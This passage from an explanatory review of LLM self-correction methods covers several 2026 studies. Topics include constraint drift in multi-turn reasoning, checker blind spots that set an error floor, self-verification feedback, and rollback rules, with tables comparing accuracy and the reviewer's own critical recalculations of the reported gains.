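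ExeCRE instead estimates each program's error rate statistically from its pattern of agreement across all the inputs. If no program scores at least 0.95 for reliability, the system uses only the few tests that come with the problem. With DeepSeek V3.2, it used only those tests on 49% of problems, and 87% of the slow programs it used were correct.

Cutting false alarms by almost 90% improved final accuracy over TextGrad by only 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 1.0 point for Qwen, so much of the benefit may be fewer wasted revisions.

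### Consistent records and inconsistent answers

A solver can check every constraint at once. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) tests this on 816 problems about logic grids, schedules and seating plans. The user adds constraints over four to ten rounds, and the model gives a complete answer in each round. A model extracts the constraints from the conversation, and the system keeps a list of them.

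The solver checks for two kinds of fault. The first is a contradiction, where the stored constraints can't all hold, for example because they both require and forbid a Tuesday shift for Bob. Every problem has a solution, so a contradiction must come from a wrongly recorded constraint. The second is "satisfiable drift", where the stored constraints are consistent but the answer breaks them, for example by scheduling Bob on Tuesday when they rule that out.

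When constraints contradict one another, the solver returns a minimal conflicting set. When an answer breaks a listed constraint, the feedback shows that there is a conflict but doesn't identify the constraint. The model then has up to two attempts at repair.

| Model | Best accuracy without repair | Accuracy with repair | Alarms: contradictions | Alarms: answer breaks list | Final errors: contradictions | Final errors: answer breaks list |
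|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 30.0% | 1 | 12,089 | 0 | 3,970 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.4% | 38.2% | 212 | 10,489 | 66 | 3,438 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.7% | 68.7% | 2 | 5,300 | 1 | 1,774 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.0% | 62.7% | 4 | 6,255 | 2 | 2,115 |

Kawada emphasises that 98% to 100% of the errors left after repair were answers that broke a consistent list. But contradictions were rare to begin with. Only Qwen3-32B had more than four contradiction alarms, and it still had 66 contradictions at the end. The alarms include repeated attempts at the same round, so a repair rate can't be calculated from these numbers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well models repair contradictions.

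Repair worked well when an answer was incomplete. After feedback, the two Qwen models corrected 65.5% and 69.8% of these answers, but only 4.0% and 5.5% of answers that broke the list. GPT-OSS-20B corrected 33.3% of the answers that broke the list.

The solver had flagged almost every final error, so the correction rate was low because the models failed to fix the errors. Telling the model which constraint it broke might help, and a solver can easily identify the constraint. Kawada proposes this but did not test it.

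Kawada says the models "forget" earlier commitments, but the repair method puts the stored list of constraints in the prompt, so the models still had access to them. The task also becomes harder as constraints accumulate. Even with repair, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 93% in the first round to 40% in the tenth. The problems gain about 1.7 constraints per round, so a steady 95% chance of satisfying each constraint would produce a similar fall, from about 92% to 42%, without any forgetting.

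### Mistakes that the checker always accepts

Some mistakes look right to a checker every time, and a loop that relies on that checker will leave them alone. Rajput and colleagues call the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts its blind spot, β. If a share q of the answers is wrong at the start, the checker accepts a share qβ of all answers although they are wrong. If nothing else corrects these mistakes, they set a floor:

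long-run error ≈ q × β

With q = 40% and β = 10%, the floor is 4%. The final error can be higher when the model revises rejected answers, because each failed revision is another wrong answer that may pass the check. It was 10.8% in the earlier example, which used the same q and β.

Rajput and colleagues derived the floor for a different kind of loop, in which a cheap model answers, a stronger one checks and replaces rejected answers, and the cheap model then trains on the replacements. They demonstrated it only in a simulation, where 43.8% of the answers were wrong at first and the checker accepted 76.4% of those, so the predicted floor was 33.4%. The error that reached users settled lower, at 24.9%, because training on the mistakes the checker caught also fixed some that it missed. With a perfect checker, this error fell to zero.

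They also measured blind spots in real models. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from a related 14-billion-parameter model. This fits Li's suggestion that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. A stronger checker reduces the blind spot but also rejects some correct answers. On the hard competition problems, GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the correct ones.

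Evaluating the results with the same checker hides the errors it misses. In one training run, the checker's estimate of the error stayed near 3% while the true error ranged from 14% to 32%. Adding checkers helps if they have different blind spots. In the simulation, four checkers with independent blind spots lowered the error floor from 25% to 14%, while checking a random 40% of the answers against the truth lowered it only to 22%.

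A model that checks its own answers is likely to have the same blind spots when checking as when answering. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models answered questions about medical images and used their own verdicts on their answers as feedback. Their average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% over five rounds. A modified check that accepted fewer wrong answers led to higher final accuracy on all five sets of questions.

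### Going back to an earlier version

Rollback means keeping the old version and restoring it if the new one looks worse. A right answer is then lost only if the revision breaks it and the checker misses the error. If revision breaks 20% of right answers and the checker misses a tenth of those cases, 2% of right answers are lost, so k is 2%.

*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) combines rollback with two other controls. It classifies each mistake as faulty arithmetic, a gap in the logic or a false premise, and gives the model a matching instruction. It also checks for oscillation, in which an answer returns to what it was two rounds earlier, and then picks the version with the fewest apparent problems. In one example, GPT-4 added discounts of 20% and 15% to get 35%. After receiving an instruction that the second discount applied to the reduced price, it calculated 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, a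 total discount of 32%.

On 440 reasoning tasks, CyberCorrect raised accuracy from 58.4% to 79.8%, compared with 73.6% for the best competing method. Removing the matched instructions lowered accuracy by 5.6 points and removing rollback lowered it by 2.7, so a good diagnosis seems to have mattered more than the ability to roll back. Removing the whole stopping procedure, which includes oscillation detection, lowered accuracy by 3.1 points and raised the share of tasks that oscillated from 3.6% to 10.3%.

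Wu, Liu and Shu also report 41% less "overshoot", their term for corrections that make an answer worse. But they measure overshoot with the same error score that the system uses to trigger rollback. The improvement seems smaller when measured by accuracy. CyberCorrect corrected 68.7% of the wrong answers, which would have brought accuracy to 87.0% if it had kept every right answer. Its actual accuracy was lower, so it must have corrupted about 12% of the right answers, compared with about 15% for the rival.

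The checks also came from GPT-4 itself, so these results don't show what rollback can do with outside feedback. Rollback averaged 14.7 model calls per task, against 6.2 for the rival. A majority vote over five answers reached 67.5%, but the comparison doesn't include a vote over fifteen, which would use about as many calls as rollback.

A stricter form of rollback replaces the old answer only when the evidence for the new one is strong. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had another model vote eight times on each version and kept the old one unless the new one received at least five more votes. They compared this rule with always making five revisions and with a stopping rule based on estimated correction and corruption rates. In the three "stress" settings below, they deliberately gave the model a mismatched prompt.

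| Final accuracy on school mathematics | No revision | Five forced revisions | Stopping by estimated rates | Strict rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, favourable | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, stress | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral 7B, stress | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, stress | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

Forced revision sharply lowered accuracy in all three stress settings. A better checker could not have prevented this, because a forced revision goes ahead regardless of the checker's result. In a separate test with a much more accurate checker, five forced revisions still lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 9.7%.

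In the Llama setting, the checker accepted right answers only 3 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so the estimated rates were badly off and the stopping rule failed. Strict rollback still lost only 1 point compared with no revision. Its five-vote margin protects against a poor checker because chance rarely produces such a large difference. But the margin also blocks some good revisions, and in the favourable setting it lost almost half of the gain from five forced revisions.
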